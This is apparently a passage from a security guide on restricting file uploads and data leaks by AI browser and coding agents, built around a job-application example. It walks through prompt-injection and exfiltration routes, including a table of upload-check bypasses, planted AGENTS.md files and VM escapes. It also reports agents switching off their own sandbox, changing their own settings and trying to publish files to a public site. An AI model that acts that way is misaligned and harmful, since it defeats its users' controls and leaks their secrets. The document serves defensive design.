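1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a list that gives requests meaningful names. On Amazon, for example, one kind of request would have the name "PlaceOrder".
2. The developers, or another trusted party, write policies that allow or deny these actions, or allow them under a condition. One policy might permit orders up to a maximum price.
3. When the user types a task, a language model predicts which websites the agent needs, then picks the smallest set of policies that would let it finish. This model sees the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so hidden text in a page can't influence its choice.
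4. The user reviews the chosen policies in a dialog, changes them if necessary and confirms.
5. A browser extension checks every request against the policies, which stay fixed until the user changes them.

A policy can also count requests. Meng and colleagues give the example of an agent that may check out a shopping cart worth less than $50. Without a counter, the agent could buy two carts at $49 each.

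They tested the selection step on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. They also tested whether the models could identify the right website and fill in values such as a maximum price.

| What the model had to get right | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website, when the task named one | 205 of 205 | 205 of 205 | 191 of 205 |
| The set of policies | 207 of 209 | 204 of 209 | 201 of 209 |
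| The policies and their values, for shopping | 31 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 27 of 32 |

Some errors stopped the agent from finishing its task, while others gave it permissions it didn't need. In one case, the task was to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, but the model chose a policy for adding items to the shopping cart. The user can correct such mistakes in the dialog, but only if she reads it carefully.

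To test enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. They wrote 12 attack scripts for GitLab, a website for software projects. The scripts tried, for example, to steal access tokens and delete a project. With policies that allowed the agent only to read and write GitLab issues, CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

This is good evidence that the extension enforces its rules, but each attack needed an action that the policies prohibited. An attack that used only permitted actions, such as making the agent post a secret in a comment, would succeed. The system also slows browsing a little. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 with 300 entries.

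If jobs.example published a sitemap, a CELLMATE policy could let Ana's agent submit one application and stop it from changing her account's email address. But the policy couldn't replace the path check, because CELLMATE assumes that the agent has no access to local files. A request to submit an application may look the same whether it carries the CV or the private key.

Also, the extension can act on an upload request only after the page has the file. It doesn't inspect WebSockets, which are long-lived connections that let a page send data without making a new request each time. A hostile page that CELLMATE had allowed could therefore send the file through a WebSocket.

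### Origin sets in Chrome

Google's Chrome team designed a broader limit that needs no help from websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins that the browser keeps for each session with its Gemini agent. The agent may read content from origins in the read-only set, and may also click and type on those in the read-writable set.

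If a frame comes from an origin outside both sets, the browser doesn't show its content to the model. An advertisement on the jobs.example page then couldn't mislead the agent or receive anything from it. This rule wouldn't block hidden text that an employer put in the job description, because that text comes from jobs.example.

A gating function decides which origins belong in the sets. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a separate model checks whether it is relevant to the user's task. Parker states that the gating functions aren't exposed to untrusted web content. The browser's code then enforces the sets as a hard limit, but their contents depend partly on the model's judgement. If the model wrongly accepts an origin, the browser will let the agent use it.

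The design was only partly in place when Parker described it in December 2025. Chrome tracked the read-writable set but had not yet added the separate read-only set. Parker wrote that the team would adjust the system after seeing how it affected people's tasks.

Origin sets limit where an agent can act, but not which files it can upload there. If jobs.example were in the read-writable set, the sets would let the agent upload Ana's CV, passport scan or private key to it. Meng and colleagues similarly criticise the sets for offering only two broad levels of access to each website. A host could use origin sets to limit browsing and the five-part rule to decide whether to allow each upload.

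### Who must not widen the list

CELLMATE and Chrome both keep web content away from the component that decides what the agent may do. By the same principle, only the user, or a program that uses only the user's instructions, can add to a list of approved files. The agent can't, because it may be following instructions written by a stranger. A website can request a file but can't approve its own request.

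OpenClaw broke this principle. Besides browser uploads, it could send images and other media from the user's disk, and it checked their paths against a list of approved folders. Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces the maintainers' advisory on a function called `appendLocalMediaParentRoots`, which added the folders containing requested media files to that list. A request could therefore expand the list used to check it.

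If Ana's agent had asked to send /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519 as media, such a function would have added /home/ana/.ssh to the approved folders. The path check would then have found the key inside an approved folder and accepted it. Resolving links and ".." segments correctly would have made no difference, because the key really was in a folder that the function had wrongly approved.

The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.28, and OpenClaw fixed it in 2026.3.31. GitLab's *GHSA-57gh-m6rq-54cf* (2026) lists model-initiated reading of arbitrary files and credential theft as possible results. The maintainers considered the impact narrower, because the flaw required a configuration that already let tools extend the list of folders.

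Outside severity ratings differ, with 6.0 ("medium") in OSV's *CVE-2026-41366* (2026) and 7.2 ("high") in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32291* (2026). The higher score is for an attacker who could read and change data, and the lower one is for an attacker who could only read it.

Developers can test for this kind of mistake by recording the approved list and then requesting a harmless file that isn't on it. The host should refuse the request and leave the list unchanged. It should also refuse a second request for the same file, which could succeed if the first request changed the rules after the check.

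An agent can also widen its permissions by editing the host's settings. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that when a sandbox blocked a command in the coding assistant Cursor, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the hostile page contained no instruction to do so. Ana's grants and the list of approved directories should therefore be stored where the agent's tools can't write, and the host shouldn't offer a tool that changes them.

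When several people set limits, the host should allow only what all of them permit. In Claude Desktop, for example, users can attach only folders inside the administrator's list. If Ana's employer approves /home/ana/outbox and Ana approves only cv.pdf in that folder, the agent gets only cv.pdf. Merging the two lists would give it the whole outbox.

### Downloads as an approved directory

Letting agents upload from the Downloads folder may be convenient, because people often upload documents they have recently downloaded, but websites can also put files there. A page can start a download without the user's approval and choose the file's name and contents. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* notes that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads to this folder without asking where each file should go.

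In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that someone may have used this against coding agents. The report describes a file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read files with this name when they start work in a folder and treat them as the user's instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install malicious software. Forever Security's product stopped the installation.

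The researchers then ran the file themselves, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings, and the changes applied to every later session on the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code resisted that approach better, but a different file got it to send its user's login token to the researchers in about half of attempts.

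TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers couldn't determine how the customer's file got there and assumed that a browser had downloaded it from a compromised site. Forever also sells protection against such attacks, but the finding that matters most for uploads has some outside support. Clubic writes that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration page, which did save a harmless file to the visitor's computer.

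If Ana approved her Downloads folder for uploads, a website could plant a file called cv-latest.pdf there. An agent told to attach her newest CV might choose it, and an employer would receive a stranger's document in her name. If the agent opened the file to check it, it would also read any instructions the file contained. The folder probably also holds bank statements and tickets that Ana never meant to send to an employer.

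The Downloads folder can become an approved upload directory without anyone choosing it. Forever found that about half of its customers ran a coding agent in that folder. If such an agent starts Playwright's server there and sends no roots, the server allows uploads from Downloads.

Ana should use a separate outbox and copy documents into it herself. The agent's own downloads, such as PDF job descriptions, should go to a different folder that it can't upload from. To send one of them to an employer, she can open it, check it and move it to the outbox.

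## Does asking the user before each upload help?

Asking the user before each upload helps when prompts are rare and show enough for the user to judge the upload. It is not enough to protect a private key, because people often approve requests they should refuse. There appears to be no public study of upload prompts, so the evidence comes from people supervising agents on other tasks, such as running commands, spending money or sharing personal data.

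### What only the user knows

Ana knows things her host can't infer, such as which of the two CVs in her outbox this employer should see. A rule she wrote in advance may also not fit the task. For example, the application form may turn out to belong to forms.example, and she then has to decide whether that company may have her CV.

People seem to want to decide whether such documents are shared. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what an imagined assistant could share. For travel documents in cloud storage, such as passport scans, participants chose "always share" 17.8% of the time and "yes, but ask me next time" 56.3%. These were written scenarios, but they are the closest match in the studies to Ana's passport scan.

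Asking also stops some unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the required actions.

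A person can correctly refuse an upload without understanding the attack. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative web pages, supervisors often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided tricks they hadn't identified. Ana might likewise refuse to send a file from .ssh because the request looks odd, without knowing about the hidden text.

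### How often people approve

Users tend to approve permission prompts when they see them often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely. However, a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

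To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Ana might be more careful with her own disk. But the testers had equally little at stake throughout each session, so the low stakes don't explain why they became less careful as it went on.

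Yan compared three ways of asking users for approval. The first group had to approve each action. For the second, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest, including all the overreaching actions. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Permission design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
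|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| Model decides when to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

The group with its own rules was the least protected. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan can't say why, and the approval rates aren't fully comparable because this group saw prompts only for actions it had set to "ask". After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in blocking between this group and the first remained reliable. Still, the third group approved more overreach than the first despite seeing fewer prompts, so showing fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful.

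Two of the overreach actions involved private information. A "never" rule would have blocked both without interfering with any task, since no task required them, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". When prompted, 15 of the 23 let the agent read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. Some people also approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where the researcher could compare the two answers.

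An attacker can also benefit from the user's trust in the agent. Wu and colleagues found that participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they believed the task needed it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed an attack. That study didn't specifically test approval prompts, but it suggests that Ana would often fail to realise that a request came from a stranger.

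Users may also not notice that they have stopped paying attention. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often stopped overseeing an agent effectively without realizing it.

### When nobody is there to answer

Ana may start ten applications and go to lunch. If a prompt appears while she is away, the host has to treat no response as a refusal. If it approved the upload after a countdown instead, an attacker could succeed by waiting, and an upload can't be undone.

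Products handle an absent user in different ways. When Anthropic's coding agent runs without an interface, it ends the run if the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. Microsoft's prerelease documentation for computer-using agents describes sending the question to a person chosen in advance. That person needs to know enough about the task, because a colleague who doesn't know which job Ana is applying for can only guess at the answer.

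Ana can approve expected uploads before she leaves. She grants jobs.example one upload of cv.pdf, and the agent can then attach it without a prompt. If a website requests anything else, the host blocks the upload and leaves the application for her to finish.

### What a useful prompt shows

The prompt needs to give Ana the facts that would change her answer.

- The canonical path of the original file. The staging copy's random folder would mean nothing to her.
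- A preview made from the staging copy, so that she sees the version the browser will send. It lets her distinguish the two CVs.
- The receiving origin, which may differ from the address bar.
- The task in her own words, copied from her request. The agent's summary of the task could already reflect the attacker's instructions.
- Where the path came from. The host can search Ana's messages and the web content it has passed to the model for the path.

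The last item can be wrong because a page can describe a file without giving its path, or encode the path so that a search misses it. The host should write "from your request" only when it finds the path in the request, and "chosen by the agent" when it finds no source. If the path appears in both the request and a page, the host should report both.

For the CV, the prompt could look like this:

```
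Send this file to https://jobs.example?

File        /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf
Preview     [image of the first page]   2 pages, changed 3 October
Your task   "Apply for the job at jobs.example and attach
            /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf"
Path        From your request

The website can read the file as soon as you send it.

[Don't send]     [Send once]
```

For the private key, the host shows a notice without a button to send it:

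```
Upload blocked. Nothing was sent.

File        /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519
Preview     Hidden: files in this folder can give access to
            other computers
Requested   By a page at https://jobs.example
Your task   "Apply for the job at jobs.example and attach
            /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf"
Path        From web content, not from your request

[Stop the task]     [Continue without this file]
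```

The host can write this notice from the path, without opening the key file. If the notice showed the key's contents, an agent that works from screenshots might read them.

Evidence that better prompts lead to better decisions is limited. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Yan's prompts described the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and people still approved much of the overreach. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to verify. A page preview and a web address take little effort to verify, but nobody appears to have tested whether they would reduce mistaken uploads.

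### Before the page has the file

The page's scripts can read a file as soon as it is selected, so the host has to ask the user before it gives the browser the file. A prompt when the agent clicks "Submit application" can still prevent an incomplete application, but it comes too late to protect the CV. Comet's warning also came too late to protect the credentials.

In the upload handler, the question comes after the path check and before the last check of the origin:

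```
copy = check_path(path, origin)
if no grant covers copy, origin and task:
    answer = ask_user(path, copy, origin, task, source_of_path)
    unless answer is "send" and arrives in time: refuse
    create a grant for copy, origin and task, with 1 upload
require that origin_of(frameId) is still origin
use_grant(copy, origin, task)
send DOM.setFileInputFiles
```

The host checks the origin after the question because Ana may take several minutes to answer. Her approval covers only the staging copy.

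Asking earlier can also work if the question is specific. A general "Allow uploads?" at the start of a session gives Ana nothing to judge. But the host can show her a plan to send cv.pdf to https://jobs.example before the agent opens any web page, so hidden text on a page can't have altered the plan. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four kinds of supervision with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were visible didn't improve as much.

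### Why the host draws the prompt

If the web page drew the prompt, a hostile site could label the private key "cv.pdf". Letting the model write the prompt is also risky, because hidden text that gets it to request the key can also get it to describe the key as a required identity document. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the material its classifier reviews, so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action. The prompt Ana sees needs the same protection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that human review is meaningful only if the person can independently see what the agent is doing.

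The host has its own record of the path, the frame's origin and Ana's request, so it can fill in the prompt without the model. It should draw the prompt outside the page, in a window the agent's tools can't click. If the agent controls the whole screen, Ana would need to answer on her phone or in a window that ignores simulated input, because the agent could otherwise approve its own upload. The "Send once" button should also stay inactive for a moment after it appears, as in Roesner and colleagues' design.

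### When to allow, ask or refuse

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning each kind of consequential action to an explicit form of oversight. For uploads, the host can divide requests like this:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| A grant matches the file, origin, task, time and number of uploads | Allow silently |
| The file is in the outbox, but no grant covers it or the receiving origin | Ask |
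| The file is in the outbox and its path appears only in web content | Ask, with the source marked |
| The file is outside the outbox | Refuse |
| The file looks like a key or password list, even in the outbox | Refuse |
| The origin is unknown or a check fails | Refuse |
| Ana has already refused this file for this origin and task | Refuse without asking again |

Silent approval keeps prompts rare. Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing its coding agent cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent had to ask only when it crossed a set boundary. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure covers coding work. An upload host might cut prompts by less, since each new employer's site is a new origin.

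People who tire of prompts may also make their permissions too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Ana's prompt therefore has a "Send once" button but no "Always allow" button.

Asking Ana works for mistakes that she can recognise and whose consequences she can tolerate. A similar incident happened at Anthropic, when an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the system asked the user what to do next. Under the division above, the system would also ask if the destination changed, because the grant covers only one origin.

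Asking Ana before each upload is not enough to protect the private key. Suppose hidden text gets the agent to request the key in 1% of attempts. If Ana approved dangerous requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, the key would still leak in about 0.86% of attempts. At the approval rate of Yan's most careful group, it would leak in about 0.4%. If the host refuses every file outside the outbox, the agent can't upload the key even if Ana approves.

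Anthropic's own products also use refusals. Auto mode has "hard denies" for actions that its classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to outside services. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company argues for fixed limits on an agent's file and network access instead of relying only on prompts or the model's safeguards.

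Refusing too broad a category of actions blocks some that the user needs. In Yan's study, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. The outbox rule will also block some documents that Ana wants to send, but a rule against private keys should block almost nothing she wants to send, since no job application needs one.

A classifier could screen the requests in the "ask" group before Ana sees them. It would catch some that she might approve out of habit, but it makes mistakes about consent. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The host can therefore let a classifier refuse a request without asking Ana, but not approve one.

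## What can still leave the machine when uploads are confined?

Ana's host accepts uploads only from /home/ana/outbox, so her agent can't attach the private key to a form. The key's contents can still leave the laptop as typed text, through a program other than the browser, or through a flaw in the browser. A modern key file can be only about 400 characters long, which fits in a comment box or a web address. Protecting the key requires containment, which means running the agent where it can't open the key and can contact only a few servers.

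### Routes that bypass an upload check

Some routes involve no upload, and others give the upload check a path that it should accept.

| Route | Why the upload check misses it | Control that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a local file as a page | The browser displays the file without uploading it | Let the agent open only http and https addresses |
| Typing a file's contents into a form | The page receives text, not a file | Keep the file where the agent can't read it |
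| Putting the contents in a web address | The request itself carries the data | The same, plus a list of permitted servers |
| Copying a secret into the outbox | The copy has an approved path | Make the outbox read-only for the agent's tools |
| Running code in the browser controller | The code can set or drop files directly | Remove the tool, or run the controller where it can't open the secret |
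| Operating the native picker through the screen | The host receives clicks, not a path | Suppress the picker, or run the browser under an account that can't open the secret |
| Sending a file with a command-line tool | The browser takes no part | Limit the files and servers that commands can reach |
| Previewing a hostile page in a built-in browser | A script on the page reads the disk | Install the maker's fix, and run the preview in a sandbox |
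| Steering the agent through a browser extension | The requests look like the agent's own | Use a browser profile without other extensions |

In the Comet case, the agent opened local files as pages and put their contents in a web address. AWS blocks local files from being opened as pages by default in Nova Act and advises developers to give the agent only the tools its task needs. Nova Act's function for checking websites is a weaker defence against data in addresses, because the browser has probably requested the page, and so sent the data to the attacker's server, before the function checks the address.

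Typed text is hard to control because a model can repeat anything it has read. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security design for agents, therefore counts a sensitive file as leaked if an agent may both read it and send data over the network. Forbidding either permission from the start would be safe but would block many tasks, so the agent keeps its network access until it reads a sensitive file.

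This rule is too strict for Ana, because an agent that had read her CV could no longer submit the application. Her host could relax it so that, after reading the CV, the agent can still reach the websites in her grant, but no others.

Lu and colleagues also define a permission called "Visible", which lets an agent refer to a file without reading it. They intended it for passwords and keys that an agent has to use, but it suits uploads too. An agent can attach cv.pdf without reading it, so the host can give the model the file's name and withhold the contents. The agent then can't fill in Ana's work history from her CV, so she has to type it herself or put it in her request.

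A command-line tool can read and send a file without a browser. Corgea's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, which treated too many commands as safe. Planted text could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. Anthropic has fixed the flaw and disabled the affected versions.

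### Browsers built into coding assistants

Many coding assistants now include a browser in which the agent can preview the web application it is building. Forever Security examined five of them and published its results on 29 October 2026. Help Net Security explains that an ordinary browser follows three rules: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read other local files, and only the browser sets what the address bar shows. The makers had loosened their browsers' restrictions so that the agent could preview local projects or read open tabs, and in each product one of the three rules failed.

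| Product | What failed | What the maker did | On 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a command, once the user pressed Enter | Patched it in three weeks without replying to Forever | Fixed (1 October) |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page could put a false address in the address bar | Fixed it before Forever filed a report | Fixed (13 October) |
| OpenAI Codex | A local page could read the rest of the disk | Had not replied to a report of 27 July | Open |
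| VS Code | A local page could read the rest of the disk | Microsoft declined the report | Open |
| Claude Desktop | A local page could read the rest of the disk | Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted another company's | Fixed |

The last three flaws would expose Ana's key. In Forever's demonstration, a developer asks the assistant to set up a project that looks like a dull financial report. The assistant offers a link to a page in the project, the developer clicks it, and a script on the page searches the disk and sends out what it finds. On Forever's test machine, this included SSH keys. The script didn't have to guess where files were, because macOS keeps a hidden index in each folder the user has opened in Finder.

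An upload check would never have run. A well-trained model wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because the assistant only did what the developer asked. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its project folder, but the restriction didn't cover web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start. Codex had no folder restriction.

Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports, citing Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks a developer whether to trust a project folder. Presumably they reasoned that a trusted project can already run its own programs on the computer, so a page that reads files gives an attacker little he didn't already have. Forever's researcher Gal Weizman replied that everyone accepts the prompt because an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, so the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

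The makers' argument is sound for a developer who knows that granting trust allows code to run, but weaker for someone who clicks on a report expecting only to read it. Anthropic's response was also inconsistent. It declined Forever's report of 23 July, then accepted one that another security company, Noma Security, filed the next day. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, Anthropic rated the flaw in Noma's report 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic's first patch blocked the direct way to read files, but Noma got around it with a web worker. Version 1.30096.1 blocked both methods.

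KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) describes Forever's report as partly advertising but its technical details as well documented. No fix for Codex or VS Code had been reported by early December, though OpenAI or Microsoft may have released one without publicizing it. Meanwhile, users of either product can avoid the preview by opening a project's pages in an ordinary browser, which still applies the second rule.

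### Leaks between websites

Some of Ana's private information is already in the browser, such as her email in another tab or the address she typed into a form. Browsers protect it with the same-origin policy, which stops one origin's scripts from reading another origin's pages. An agent can get around this policy by reading one page and typing what it read into another.

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents in late January and early February 2026. They built test pages containing frames from another origin, asked each agent to summarise pages and fill in fields, and recorded what it did.

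| Agent | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages on request | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in its logged-in state |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
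| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four agents weaken the separation between origins, because each can read a frame from one website and type into a page from another. For their users, the same-origin policy protects only as well as the model resists prompt injection. Copilot could read other tabs freely but couldn't type into pages, so a hostile page had no obvious way to get the data out.

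Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft only on Atlas, where a page could steal from a frame inside it and vice versa. When they asked the agents to do whatever a test page instructed, Atlas complied, but Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. The researchers attribute the refusals to the models' training, which a better attack might overcome.

The second direction matters more for Ana. Suppose jobs.example shows a preview of her CV after the upload, and the same page contains a frame from ads.example. Her grant stops the host from sending the file to ads.example, but hidden text in the frame could still get an agent like Atlas to copy the CV's text into the frame. The advertiser would then have the information the grant was meant to keep from it.

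Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers hadn't answered when the paper appeared. The products have changed since the tests. OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026, the same month in which Anthropic made its Chrome extension generally available, according to a reference in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). The table therefore describes the products as they were in early 2026, and a new test might find more or fewer agents in the first group.

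Such leaks can happen without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize a page and put the summary in a text box on that page. If the page contains a frame from another website, the agent may include the frame's contents, giving the page data that its scripts could never have read. In tests of five browsers and six models, agents leaked data between origins both with and without an attack. The security company Trail of Bits, which carried out its own attacks on several browsers, also blames inadequate isolation in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026).

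### Malicious extensions

A browser extension can mislead an agent without planting text on a website. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

Earlier flaws show how much an extension can gain this way. *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one that let an extension with basic permissions take over Chrome's Gemini panel and use it to reach local files, the camera and the microphone. The extension could not have used any of these itself, so this is another confused deputy. Google patched the flaw in January 2026. Lyons reports in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that any extension able to control Dispatch,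 a feature that passes tasks to Claude Desktop, can make Claude Desktop run code on the computer. She says Anthropic had known since May and had not acted.

If an extension steers Ana's agent, the host's path check still blocks the key, because the check doesn't depend on who made the request. The rules about tasks are easier to get around, because an extension that can type into the agent's chat can open a task in Ana's name, and the host may treat the words as hers. Ana should give the agent a browser profile with no other extensions, and the host should ask for her approval in a window outside the browser.

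### Containment step by step

Containment limits what the agent can reach, on the assumption that it will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. The operating system or a separate machine should enforce that limit, because a check inside the agent's program is easier to get around. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the program would also control the check.

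Ana could set up containment as follows.

1. Choose a boundary, such as a separate user account, a container, a virtual machine or a remote browser. Put the browser, its controller and the agent's command tools inside. Keep the host's checks and Ana's grants outside.
2. Share the outbox with the inside, read-only, and share nothing else. The agent can then read cv.pdf but can't add a file to the outbox.
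3. Give the agent a separate folder for its downloads, and refuse uploads from it.
4. Start a new browser profile without saved passwords, signed-in accounts or extensions.
5. Route all network traffic through a proxy outside the boundary. The proxy allows the servers that the task needs and refuses all others, including other devices on Ana's home network. It also looks up server names itself, because a lookup can carry data inside the name.
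6. Test from the inside. Try to read a harmless file in Ana's home folder, save a file in the outbox and open a website that isn't on the list. All three attempts should fail.

A separate account is the easiest boundary to set up, but it depends on ordinary file permissions. These normally keep other accounts out of .ssh but may let them read some of Ana's other folders.

A container gives programs their own view of the disk, but they still share the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in ten years for Docker, the best-known container system, five with severity scores above 9. They count only one for gVisor, which places a second, smaller kernel between the programs and the real one. Researchers have probably searched Docker harder because it has far more users, so the difference in safety may be smaller than the difference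 in counts.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and offers stronger isolation, but it is harder to set up and to exchange files with. A remote browser protects Ana's key even better because the key was never on that machine. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* describes one example, OpenAI's Codex Cloud, in which the agent operates a browser and a desktop inside the company's cloud. However, the provider also holds any passwords Ana types there.

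Even a well-isolated virtual machine fails to protect the user's files if the wrong folder is shared with it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine on the user's Mac and was supposed to work only in folders the user had connected. But the program also shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine's administrator account. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux flaw to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The agent could then read and change files across the Mac, including SSH keys, without a permission prompt.

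Accomplish AI estimated that this affected about 500,000 users. Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix. Newer versions run tasks in the cloud by default, but people who chose to run Cowork locally were still exposed in July 2026. If the program had shared only the connected folders, the agent could not have used the same Linux flaw to reach files outside them.

Users can't always tell what a product does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of published safety information, found no documented sandbox or other containment for Comet, apart from measures against prompt injection. Ana can learn more by running the tests in step 6 than by reading the product's description.

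### What Ana's agent could still leak

Suppose Ana has followed these steps. Her outbox contains cv.pdf, an older CV with her salary history, and a passport scan. The proxy allows only jobs.example and forms.example. Suppose also that hidden text has taken over the agent completely.

| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the private key | Fails | The key isn't inside the boundary |
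| Put the CV's text in an address on the attacker's server | Fails | The proxy refuses the server |
| Attach the passport scan at jobs.example | Fails | No grant covers the scan |
| Type the passport number into a form at jobs.example | Succeeds | The agent can read the scan, and the proxy allows the website |
| Send Ana's old salary to a dishonest employer through the messaging system at jobs.example | Succeeds | The website delivers the message |

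The last two attempts succeed because the agent can read more than the task needs. Ana's host can prevent them by sharing only the staging copy of cv.pdf instead of the whole outbox. The agent then can't reach the passport scan or the older CV, just as it can't reach the key.

The agent could still leak the CV, the text of Ana's request and whatever she has entered at jobs.example. It can send these only to the two permitted websites, but the attacker may have an account on one of them. A list of permitted servers works best when it contains only small websites with one owner. If it includes a large file-sharing or email service, the attacker can receive the data in his own account there, and a proxy that checks only server names can't distinguish his account from Ana's.

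Network limits can also have flaws. Cybernews mentions a researcher who accused Anthropic of quietly fixing two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's network sandbox that could have let attackers bypass its restrictions.

Unless the model runs on Ana's own computer, the company that runs it also receives everything the agent reads, including the text of her CV. The network limits have to allow this connection or the agent can't work. Ana can reduce what the company receives by letting the agent attach files without opening them.

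### Scanning what goes out

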